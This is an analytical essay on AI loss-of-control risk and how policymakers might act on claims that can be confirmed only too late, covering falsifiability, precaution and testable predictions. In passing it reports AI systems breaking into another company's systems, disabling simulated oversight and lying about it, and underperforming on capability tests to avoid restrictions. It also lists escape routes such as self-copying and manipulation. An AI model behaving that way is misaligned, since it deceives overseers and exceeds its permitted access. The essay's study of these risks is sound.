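# Acting on AI risk claims that could only be confirmed once it is too late

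## What it means for proof to arrive too late

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The definition comes from the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. Nobody has seen such an event. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

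People who worry about AI often predict that a sufficiently capable system, trained by present methods, would irreversibly escape human control. Their reasoning starts with training, in which developers optimise a model against a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they intend. The model can therefore end up with goals that conflict with theirs, which researchers call misalignment. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That error was harmless, but people might be unable to correct a similar one in a system that could conceal its actions, copy itself to other computers and resist shutdown.

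This prediction is awkward for anyone who has to respond to it, such as a minister drafting a bill, because the observation that would settle it is the escape itself.

### Three conditions

The prediction is hard to act on because the harm is grave and hard to reverse, the decisive evidence is the harm itself or comes with it, and protective measures work only if they are in place beforehand. Decisive evidence here means an observation that would settle a claim for nearly all informed people, rather than only shift the odds. If any one of these three conditions were absent, most of the difficulty would disappear. If the harm could be undone, people could learn by trial and error. If decisive evidence came early, they could wait for it, and if protective measures still worked after the harm occurred, late proof would be good enough.

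The word "irreversibly" matters because it limits the prediction to cases where humans can never regain control. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts uses a weaker definition of loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (UN, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). A system could meet that definition for an afternoon before someone found a way to shut it down.

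The same event can be read as evidence for different claims. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) attributes the break-in to a failure of corporate oversight, which it says existing liability law could deal with. The panel partly supported both readings. Its default interpretation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It declined to predict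 severe loss of control, but did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

So an incident with real victims did not settle the claim, and it is hard to see how any incident of this kind could. People stopped it, and an incident that people can stop does not test the part of the claim about irreversibility, however much it changes the likelihood of the rest.

Laboratory results have a similar problem. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so, but a skeptic can reply that the instruction prompted this behavior. Reassuring results are no more decisive, because if the prediction is true, a system capable of escaping could probably also pass safety tests. Models now regularly recognize test prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower on capability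 tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions.

Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. The UN panel's Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) cites a study which found that the length of software task leading systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling every four to seven months. If that trend holds and a law takes three years, leading systems would by then handle tasks between 35 and 500 times as long as those the law's drafters had in mind. Some protective steps also have a hard deadline. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them, so any safeguard that depends on withholding them has to come before publication.

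*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a thought experiment to illustrate what happens if AI speeds up research and institutions do not keep pace. If the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only a day to decide, the American course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The acceleration is a forecast, and anyone who rejects it has less reason to prepare early, but legislatures are certainly slow.

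### Claims that only look similar

Two kinds of claim sit close to this one and call for different handling.

Suppose someone claims that a machine has a hostile intention that will never show in anything it does. No observation could count for or against that claim, and a policymaker can reasonably ignore it. The loss-of-control prediction, by contrast, is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. It would be false if systems past a stated level of capability ran for decades with access to money, servers and power grids, and people could still correct them and switch them off. Somebody has to state that level in advance, because otherwise any number of decades without a loss of control could be explained by saying that the systems were not capable enough yet. Even then, the only full test is to run the risk. Whether a claim must be falsifiable before anyone acts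 on it is a separate dispute.

The other related risks are those that cause small harms first. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists several that were already well established: scams, sexual imagery made without consent, biased outputs, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy. Each case hurts someone, but investigators can also learn from it. They can count the cases (though the statistics are still patchy), compare safeguards and adjust. Early action would spare victims here too, but governments can still act if they start late.

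Some risks are hard to classify. Most misuse belongs with the small harms, but help with biological weapons may not, since the first clear proof that a model had given such help could be an outbreak. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They acted without decisive evidence, and the risk meets much the same conditions as loss of control. Small harms might also provide early evidence of loss of control, and the argument over Hugging Face is in effect about whether they do.

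### Two ways of being wrong

A government can act on the prediction when it is false, or wait when it is true.

Acting on a false prediction gives up the benefits that the measures hold back. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that more than three million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. It also reports that laboratories run by AI agents have sped up the discovery of new materials more than tenfold, and that AI may have cut the work of screening scientific literature by about 60% in some research settings. How much of this a precautionary rule would sacrifice depends on its wording. A limit on autonomous agents would restrict the AI-run laboratories but not a protein predictor. A limit on "general-purpose AI" might restrict both, since Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt it to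 many tasks.

A second drawback is that a bad rule can stay in force. Some governance schemes decide which models need extra precautions by how much computation was used to train them. Developers then found ways to make models more capable by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. A government that had used up its political capital on the threshold would have a rule that burdens some developers and misses some of the systems it was meant to cover.

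Waiting for proof of a risk that turns out to be real reduces the options for responding to it. In the extreme case, people lose everything that depends on being able to correct their mistakes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares the situation to a pandemic, in which border closures work best at the start, when officials know least, and achieve little once the disease has spread. The paper concludes that the case for strong intervention can weaken even as information improves. The comparison seems right about timing, but it overstates how much evidence is available about AI. Epidemiologists facing a new virus have seen many earlier epidemics and know roughly how contagion grows, whereas there is no record of past AI escapes to reason from. Some AI policies would also be harder to reverse than a border closure.

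Acting on a false warning and ignoring a true one differ in whether humanity can recover from the error. A drug delayed by unnecessary caution usually arrives in the end, though the harm is permanent for patients who died waiting. That asymmetry counts in favour of acting early, but it cannot decide the matter alone, because it would justify almost any sacrifice to avert almost any imaginable catastrophe. The decision also has to depend on how likely the catastrophe is and how much would be sacrificed to avert it.

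The errors also differ in what people learn from them. If governments act and nothing terrible happens, the outcome looks the same whether the measures worked or the danger was never there. Opponents will call the warning a false alarm, and supporters will have no decisive evidence that it wasn't.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which 96 experts contributed, gave this predicament its current name, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on limited evidence might adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leap suddenly.

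AI capabilities made a small leap between 5 December 2024, when writing of the report ended, and its publication. In that time, OpenAI shared results from a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio, who chaired the report, said he had until recently thought out of reach. The model also solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions of which earlier models had solved 2%. Kolt and colleagues point out that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected AI to be unable to solve those problems for at least several years.

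The 2026 edition presents acting too early as a more serious risk than before, and waiting as a less serious one. Early action may now be "ineffective or even harmful" rather than just unnecessary, while waiting leaves society vulnerable rather than making mitigation impossible. The 2026 edition also goes further into the causes of the dilemma. Researchers cannot yet predict what a new model will do or reliably explain why it did it, and developers hold information about training data, safety problems and internal test results that outsiders never see. A disclosure law could make the evidence that companies keep in their files available sooner, but no law can do that for evidence about a system that does not exist yet.

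The idea has spread quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeats the 2025 passage in full. In July 2026 the UN panel made a similar point to governments, that the evidence may not exist until after the time for the decision has passed.

The problem is also older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston, described a double bind now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee which changes it needs. By the time they can see the need, daily life depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. AI in ordinary use already fits this description. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and a small number of models underpin services in healthcare, finance and education,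 so withdrawing a faulty one would disrupt all three.

In Collingridge's dilemma, late change is difficult and expensive but still possible, and the resistance comes from people and institutions with a stake in keeping things as they are. The loss-of-control prediction goes further, because the technology itself would resist change after the predicted escape, and late change might be impossible.

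### Deep uncertainty

A motor insurer knows from decades of claims roughly how many of its customers will crash next year, so it can set a premium without knowing which ones will. Economists use the word "risk" for cases like this, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known.

Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Kolt and colleagues apply the term to the regulation of AI, and loss of control seems to qualify in each respect. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads a model to a given output. Experts' estimates of the likelihood range from negligible to high enough to warrant attention, and there are no past cases to check them against. There is even minor disagreement about the value of the outcome, since some people think less human control over AI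 would be a good thing. Averaging the experts' estimates would produce a number that looks like an insurer's probability but isn't based on any record of past claims.

People respond to this in broadly three ways. Some demand testable predictions or firm evidence before costly measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites the investor Martin Casado for the view that governments should wait until they know how much risk AI adds to what already exists. Others call for precaution. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints, and UN News (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres advised governments "do not wait". A third group, including Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, doubts that anyone can forecast well enough to plan for a single future, and looks for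 measures that would work across many possible futures and that governments can revise as they learn.

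## Whether a risk claim must be falsifiable before anyone acts on it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that the fear that AI will destroy humanity is not a legitimate scientific concern because nobody can test it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out his premises: claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation rather than science, extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is both extraordinary and unfalsifiable.

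A minister who accepted this argument could dismiss the loss-of-control prediction without examining it further. But the test Andreessen applies goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who was trying to answer a different question.

### What Popper's criterion was for

Popper wanted to know what separates science from everything else. As a young man in Vienna he came across Einstein's theory of relativity and the psychoanalytic theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Relativity implied that massive bodies deflect light, in a way that seemed highly improbable to anyone who trusted Newton. Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 agreed with Einstein, but the theory would have failed if they had not. By contrast, Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict Freud or Adler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he therefore defined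 a scientific theory as one that is incompatible with some possible observation.

Popper offered falsifiability as a test of whether a theory is scientific, not of whether to take precautions. He did not think that unscientific theories were meaningless, and he accepted that they could be enlightening. His criterion gives a reason for inaction only if one also assumes that governments should act on scientific claims alone, a rule they don't follow elsewhere. For example, courts decide what a careful employer should have foreseen, and people accept this even though it isn't science.

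Two of Popper's other views matter for the dispute about AI. He held that an observation supports a theory only if someone made it while trying to refute the theory, with agreement beforehand on what would count as failure. He also thought that a scientific theory could stop being scientific. In his view, Marxism at first made testable predictions, and when these failed, its followers added assumptions to make the theory fit the facts. Whether a theory is falsifiable can therefore depend on how people treat it as well as on its content.

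### Three complaints in one word

People who call a claim about AI "unfalsifiable" may be making any of three complaints, which I will call emptiness, timing and evasion.

A claim is empty if no possible observation could refute it, such as the claim that a machine has a hostile intention it never shows. The prediction that we will lose control of AI is not empty if the person making it states the level of capability at which this would happen.

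The objection about timing is that an observation could refute the claim, but only after someone has to decide whether to act on it. This objection does apply to claims about loss of control, because the only full test of them is to take the risk they describe.

Evasion is a fault in a claim's defenders, who reinterpret every result so that it never counts against the claim. Even a testable theory can have evasive defenders, as Popper thought Marxism did. But some reinterpretation is normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper never expected a single contrary observation to refute a theory in practice, since measurements can be wrong, and that scientists often keep theories that conflict with some of the evidence.

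A minister can ignore a claim that gives no reason to expect one outcome rather than another. But a claim that nobody can check in time may still be true and important. If a claim's defenders are evasive, the minister has reason to trust them less and to look for someone who will state the claim more carefully, but their evasion doesn't show that the claim is false.

### The case for demanding earlier predictions

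The most careful version of the sceptics' case is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

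Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory supported by evidence, and they say it would be unreasonable to demand a dangerous superintelligence as proof. Pointing out that the decisive evidence would come too late therefore does not answer them. The thesis is about what present training methods produce, so it should have implications for the systems those methods have already produced. They call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

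This is a reasonable request, and other forecasts of unprecedented disasters can meet it. Nobody has seen a full-scale nuclear war, but people have good reason to believe one could kill an enormous number of people, because they know what a single bomb does to a city.

The essay illustrates the problem with a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many motives would fit the cookies, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot. Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems that behave well. Millions of people use these systems every day in situations that never came up in training, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone.

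The cookie example works partly because people have long experience of colleagues, very few of whom poison anyone. They have no such experience of AI systems more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for discounting a chatbot's friendly behaviour because developers train it repeatedly until it says friendly things. Similarly, the cookies would be less reassuring if a company had picked the colleague from thousands of applicants for seeming generous. But discounting evidence of good motives does not add evidence of bad ones, so people are left with whatever they believed beforehand, which for most would be far from certainty that the cookies are poisoned.

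*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation for the good behaviour. It suggests that AI systems may not try to escape or take over unless they are aware that they can. If so, both sides should expect weak systems to behave well, and seeing them do so does little to decide between the two views. Researchers can test this explanation by trying to make a system believe that it has a chance to escape and seeing whether it acts on that belief.

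The most damaging part of the essay is about the track record of Yudkowsky and Soares. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two did not anticipate language models or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. When new evidence seemed to go against them, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always been compatible with it. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two were reinterpreting old claims or whether those claims had always been vague enough to fit anything.

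The essay treats the friendliness of present systems as direct evidence against the theory but also calls the theory unfalsifiable, and both can't be true. There are probably two versions of the theory, a natural reading that present systems count against and a looser one that its defenders fall back on. If so, the complaint is mainly that defenders evade counterevidence, and a different advocate could answer it by saying now what would change their mind.

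### Should near-certainty come with earlier predictions?

A related argument is aimed at people who are almost sure of disaster. A blogger who writes as 1a3orn made it in a comment on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, which proposed that OpenAI make public, testable claims about its ability to control its AI. 1a3orn directed the argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, understanding MIRI to put the chance of doom above 99%. 1a3orn argued that if a model of how intelligence works is precise enough to produce that figure, it should also produce some precise predictions about what happens before the disaster.

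In the asteroid example, people would want the astronomer who forecast the impact to say where in the sky they could see the asteroid before society moved into underground bunkers. Someone who knows the orbit well enough to be sure of a collision can also say where the asteroid will be next month.

Defenders of the MIRI view often reply that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them, and sometimes they are. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. A chess player facing the best program can predict that they will lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

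These examples show less than they seem to. Physicists have measured the decay of many atoms, and chess programs have beaten many people, so confidence in both cases rests on a record. The same knowledge also yields predictions that anyone can check today, such as that half of a large sample will decay within a minute. Climate scientists who forecast conditions in 2100 can't say whether it will rain next Tuesday, but they do make predictions for 2040 and 2070. So a good model can leave most of what happens along the way unpredicted, but it would be odd if it predicted none of it.

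Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to 1a3orn in the same thread that people worried about AI had made plenty of predictions. About a decade earlier, he wrote, they had expected human-level AI within their lifetimes and no further AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest). They had also expected such AI to be unified agents rather than collections of tools, and companies and nations to sacrifice safety in a race to build it. Many people disagreed at the time. Another commenter answered that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made the main forecasts first, in the 1990s, and that MIRI's own bets about the path to such AI had mostly been wrong. 1a3orn cited an early text's prediction that clever algorithms, rather than computing power, would be the way to build intelligence. Kokotajlo thought this uncharitable because, as he recalled, algorithms account for about half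 of the progress.

Whoever deserves the credit, most of these forecasts are about how capable AI would become and how people would behave while building it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu could accept all of them and still expect people to keep control. 1a3orn asked for a successful prediction about control itself, and the list doesn't contain one.

### Is "it will be safe" any more testable?

Kokotajlo mainly argued that falsifiability is relative to the view a claim is compared with. He imagined people watching a dog in a burning room. Some predict that the fire will grow, that the room will get hotter, and that the dog will die. Several of these predictions can be tested early against the view that the fire will go out. But if someone else agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, nobody can test which of them is right before the end.

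He argued that if two theories predict the same observations up to some date, nobody can test either against the other before then. It is therefore arbitrary to call only one of them unfalsifiable and believe the other. A sceptic who agrees about everything except the disaster is making an equally untested claim, that more capable AI will stay under control.

Critics of this argument point out that the ordinary definition of falsifiability is not symmetric. Popper's own logic supports them, since he noted that one genuine counterexample refutes a universal statement. For example, a single perpetual motion machine would refute the law that there are none. Likewise, one permanent escape would refute the universal statement "No AI will ever permanently escape human control." But "Some AI will eventually escape" has no deadline, so no number of years without an escape would contradict it.

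Kokotajlo's side can answer that years without an escape do count against the prediction, but only gradually. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one on which an escape has a 10% chance each year and one on which it never happens. After ten years without an escape, the probability of the first theory falls to about 26%, and after twenty years to about 11%. But this works only because the first theory gives a probability for each year. If its defenders expect no escape until systems reach some unstated level of capability, we learn very little from years without one.

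Both sides seem to be right about different things. The claim that AI will stay safe is logically easier to refute than an open-ended prediction of disaster. But this barely helps anyone decide what to do, because the safety claim would be refuted only by the disaster itself. The objection that evidence would come too late applies equally to both claims, so it can't be a reason to believe one over the other.

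The symmetry argument does not address emptiness or evasion. Defenders have to fix emptiness by stating a capability level or a deadline. On evasion, Kokotajlo compared the two groups and said that people worried about AI had been unusually willing to write down their models and let others attack them. That may be true of some of them, including him, but it doesn't excuse anyone who has been vague.

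If neither claim can be tested against the other yet, people have to judge them on other grounds. Kokotajlo mentioned the quality of the arguments and the simplicity of the models. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu rely on the history of technology, in which cars, planes and electricity became safer as people used them and fixed the problems. Their opponents think this history is a poor guide to machines that could resist being fixed. This disagreement about starting assumptions probably explains more of the dispute than falsifiability does.

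### True claims that nobody can check

Vojtech Kovarik, an AI alignment researcher, has looked for true theories that people in a different situation would have had no way to test. In one of his examples, people have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker and know nothing of the outside world. They would probably conclude that things simply fall down, and mistakenly reject Newton's theory that all masses attract one another, because it would seem stranger and more complicated and nothing in the bunker would seem to attract anything else.

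The example is flawed because the bunker dwellers could measure the attraction between heavy balls indoors, as Henry Cavendish did in the eighteenth century. Kovarik conceded that this partly breaks the example, if the dwellers had somehow thought of the theory. The flaw shows how easily people can assume that no test exists when they just haven't thought of one.

Cosmology provides a better example. In roughly 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have faded from view, and the nearby ones will probably have merged. Astronomers living then would see a single galaxy surrounded by darkness. If one of them proposed that billions of others existed, they would be right, but nobody could check.

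Such cases show that a claim can be both untestable and true, so being untestable doesn't refute it. They don't show that untestable claims are likely to be true. Kovarik chose gravity because he already knew the answer, and imaginative bunker dwellers would have come up with many other untestable theories that were false. A dweller who was 99% sure of Newton's theory without any evidence would have been right only by luck.

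In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but point out that people should not test it directly unless they are already confident it is false. Less direct experiments also tend to require powerful AI, which would add to the danger if it is real.

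That leaves theory, and they explain the difficulty with a story about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointing straight at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle their argument, however elegant it is. And if nobody has invented calculus yet, Alice and Bob may not be able to build a realistic model.

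For AI, Kovarik and colleagues list features that a model would need before it could say anything useful about the argument for extinction:

- The model can't treat things like "human" or "harm" as basic labels, since much of the argument is about how hard these are to define.
- The AI has to be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Some possible outcomes have to represent human extinction.
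- The AI needs at least one way round the restrictions people place on it, such as copying itself, manipulating others, or interfering with the mechanism that enforces them.

Someone must also have tried to make the model resemble the real world. Each realistic feature makes the mathematics harder, and a model with all of them might be too complex for anyone to analyse. The danger could then be "invisible to current scientific methods" even if it were real.

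If so, the lack of a rigorous demonstration is only weak evidence against the danger, because people should expect this whether or not the danger is real. This is the best reply to the complaint about timing, since it explains why the evidence is missing instead of just noting that missing evidence proves nothing. But the lack of a demonstration is not evidence for the danger either, and careless defenders could use this reply to excuse any absence of evidence. Kovarik and colleagues leave less room for this by adding that researchers may be able to split the question into smaller problems and study those separately. They also note that the hypothesis implies extinction only if arbitrarily powerful optimisation is possible, which it may not be.

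### Why more confidence needs more support

All these replies work much better for someone who says "we cannot rule it out" than for someone who says "it will almost certainly happen".

A person who puts the chance of disaster at 99% leaves only 1% for every other outcome, including training that works roughly as intended, people catching the problems in weaker systems, and AI turning out to be less powerful than expected. If the argument has four steps that must all hold, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 66%. For the conclusion to reach 99%, each step would need a probability of about 99.75%. Defenders of such high estimates sometimes reply that there are many separate routes to disaster, so no single chain of steps has to hold. That could justify high confidence, but they would have to show that the routes don't all depend on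 the same assumption.

Anyone who says that recent events have made them more confident should be able to name a result that would have made them less confident, because evidence can raise confidence only if a different result would have lowered it. If no result would have lowered it, their confidence comes from reasoning alone. That isn't necessarily a fault, since mathematicians learn things by reasoning, but other mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and the case for near-certain doom is not yet in a form that lets outsiders do that.

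A modest claim about AI risk needs much less evidence than a confident one. One commenter in the *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* thread argued roughly that anyone who claims a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone has to prove it. If the claim is only that the chance is at least 5%, or that nobody knows, the commenter put the burden on whoever denies it, because nobody has a good enough model of AI to rule the danger out.

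This seems broadly right, but the commenter also concluded that the rational course, if possible, would be to stop most AI work until people know whether it is dangerous. That is a big step from a 5% chance. The commenter's example of taking a threat seriously was asteroids. After scientists learned that an impact had probably killed the dinosaurs, governments paid for a search of the sky rather than taking drastic precautions, and the risk turned out to be small. In that case, "we cannot rule it out" justified spending a moderate amount of money to find out. But astronomers could look for asteroids without making an impact more likely, whereas some ways of finding out whether AI is dangerous involve building more of it.

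Some legal principles already support acting on unproven risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI, and argues that the worst case is bad enough to justify regulation without conclusive evidence. The principle also requires governments to choose the methods that reduce the risk at the lowest cost. The General Court of the European Union went further in one respect, reading the precautionary principle as requiring authorities to put public health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests, even where the risks are only potential. Neither approach requires a claim to be falsifiable, but both leave open how much a government may take from people who don't believe in the risk.

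### Restricting people on the strength of a disputed belief

Even if a minister finds the loss-of-control prediction credible, that does not settle whether the state may use it to restrict people who don't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The idea resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called public reason. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains it, Rawls thought that people in a free society will always disagree about religion, philosophy and morality, but still coerce one another when they make laws. On fundamental political matters, they therefore owe each other reasons that don't depend on any one religious, philosophical or moral doctrine. For example, a believer who wants shops closed on Sunday can argue that workers need a day of rest,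 but shouldn't argue that God commands it.

This is a stronger objection than Andreessen's, because it doesn't require the prediction to be false, empty or even improbable. Kokotajlo's symmetry argument and Kovarik's bunker example don't answer it. However, evidence might eventually settle a forecast about AI, unlike a religious doctrine, and governments often have to act on disputed forecasts about wars, epidemics and banks. They could do very little about any of these if every reasonable doubter had a veto. The principle is more convincing as a matter of degree, with heavier restrictions needing reasons that more people can accept.

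Kapoor and Narayanan use something like such a scale in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that someone anticipates rather than harms that have occurred.
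- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can count without having all three marks, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution. They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly low on the scale and US export controls on chips as modest. They worry much more about licences for new models and restrictions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They would rather governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as defending hospitals better and screening orders for synthetic biology.

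One of their historical examples is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer because criminals might use encryption to hide their communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

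The example fits misuse, the essay's subject, better than it fits loss of control. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer is at most indirectly responsible, so a restriction on the developer has the second mark. If a system escapes because of how its developer trained it, the developer caused the harm, and the second mark mostly no longer applies. Resilience is also less of an alternative to prevention if people can't recover from the harm. The first mark would still apply to almost any measure against loss of control, and whether the third applied would depend on whether a legislature passed the measure or an official imposed it.

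The obvious reply to the argument about coercion is that inaction also imposes a risk on people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for global enforcement on the grounds that anyone who built a superintelligence, anywhere, "would threaten everyone". If there is a serious chance that this is true, a state that lets companies try to build one exposes its citizens to a danger many of them never accepted. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe.

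Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that permitting is different from forcing, and that whoever wants to use force has to justify it. This has some merit, but liberal states do stop people from endangering others. They forbid drunk driving, although most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. That law is easy to accept because no reasonable person can dismiss the crash statistics. There are no such statistics for superintelligence, so the comparison with drunk driving shows that permission is not neutral, but it doesn't show how much restriction would be fair.

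The measures in the proposed agreement are severe, and include restrictions on research that its text describes as "controversial and normally a bad idea". The stated justification for them is uncertainty over where the dangerous threshold lies. Someone who merely can't rule out a catastrophe has good reason to support a search for better evidence, but closing other people's laboratories on that basis is much harder to justify unless the chance of catastrophe is substantial or lesser measures would clearly fail.

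Some measures don't require people to settle the dispute first. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as policies that both sides support. As of their May 2026 essay, they had not seen the US federal government take concrete action on any of them.

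## Testing the parts of a claim that can be tested now

The prediction that AI will permanently escape human control combines several claims, and people can test parts of most of them now. For the prediction to come true, developers must be able to build systems capable of escaping, training must leave those systems with aims that nobody intended, and the systems must act on those aims. People must then either fail to notice or fail to stop the systems.

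Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recommend splitting the claim in a similar way, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. They suggest measuring narrower quantities rather than the probability that AI causes extinction, for example the probability that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the probability that they then stop it. Detection is timely only if a response could still work, so a monitor has failed if it raises a correct alarm an hour after a system has copied itself to a thousand computers.

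The whole claim can't be more probable than its least probable link, so a sceptic needs to refute only one. But that wouldn't rule out other routes to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe one in which people gradually hand over authority until they can't take it back, which could happen without an escape.

### Writing the predictions down

Each link needs two predictions, one from people who believe it and one from the best rival view, and both sides should make them before they see the results. A first attempt might look like this:

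| Link | What a believer should expect | What a sceptic should expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can build systems capable of escaping | Agents handle longer and harder tasks each year, including breaking into computers | Progress on long, unsupervised tasks stalls well short of that |
| Training leaves aims that nobody intended | Unwanted habits keep appearing in new models and carry over to new settings | Unwanted habits get rarer with each generation and stay close to the tasks that produced them |
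| Systems act on those aims | Models break rules more often when they have reason to think nobody is checking | Models behave much the same either way |
| People fail to notice or stop it | Monitors miss a growing share of misbehaviour as models improve | Monitors keep up |

These entries are too vague to use. "Rarer" needs a test, a number and a date, for instance fewer than one broken rule per thousand tasks on an agreed set by the end of 2027. The rival view also has to be one that somebody holds. Hardly anyone thinks AI systems never misbehave, so one more case of misbehaviour doesn't count against any widely held view.

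The last row leaves out whether people could ever regain control, which no experiment can test.

### How far a result should move someone

How much an observation should change someone's confidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival claim is true. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

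In an invented example, a minister gives the loss-of-control claim a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A test then produces a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. A later result is half as likely if the claim is true, so the odds fall to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. An adviser then points out that there has been no catastrophe yet. If both sides expected none by now, its absence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and the minister should stay at 14%.

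*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a broader version of the adviser's point. It checks a similar chain, from self-improving AI through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, against the record of 2023 to 2025 and reports that nobody had observed any of it. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the paper argues that sixty years without one should make people more sceptical that a catastrophe will happen soon.

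This argument is valid in form, because absence can be evidence, but it has force only for years in which the claim made the missing thing likely. Good believed an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and the record counts against that forecast. The record is only very weak evidence against the view that self-improvement will begin when AI can do most of the work of AI researchers. On that point, the record has started to change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

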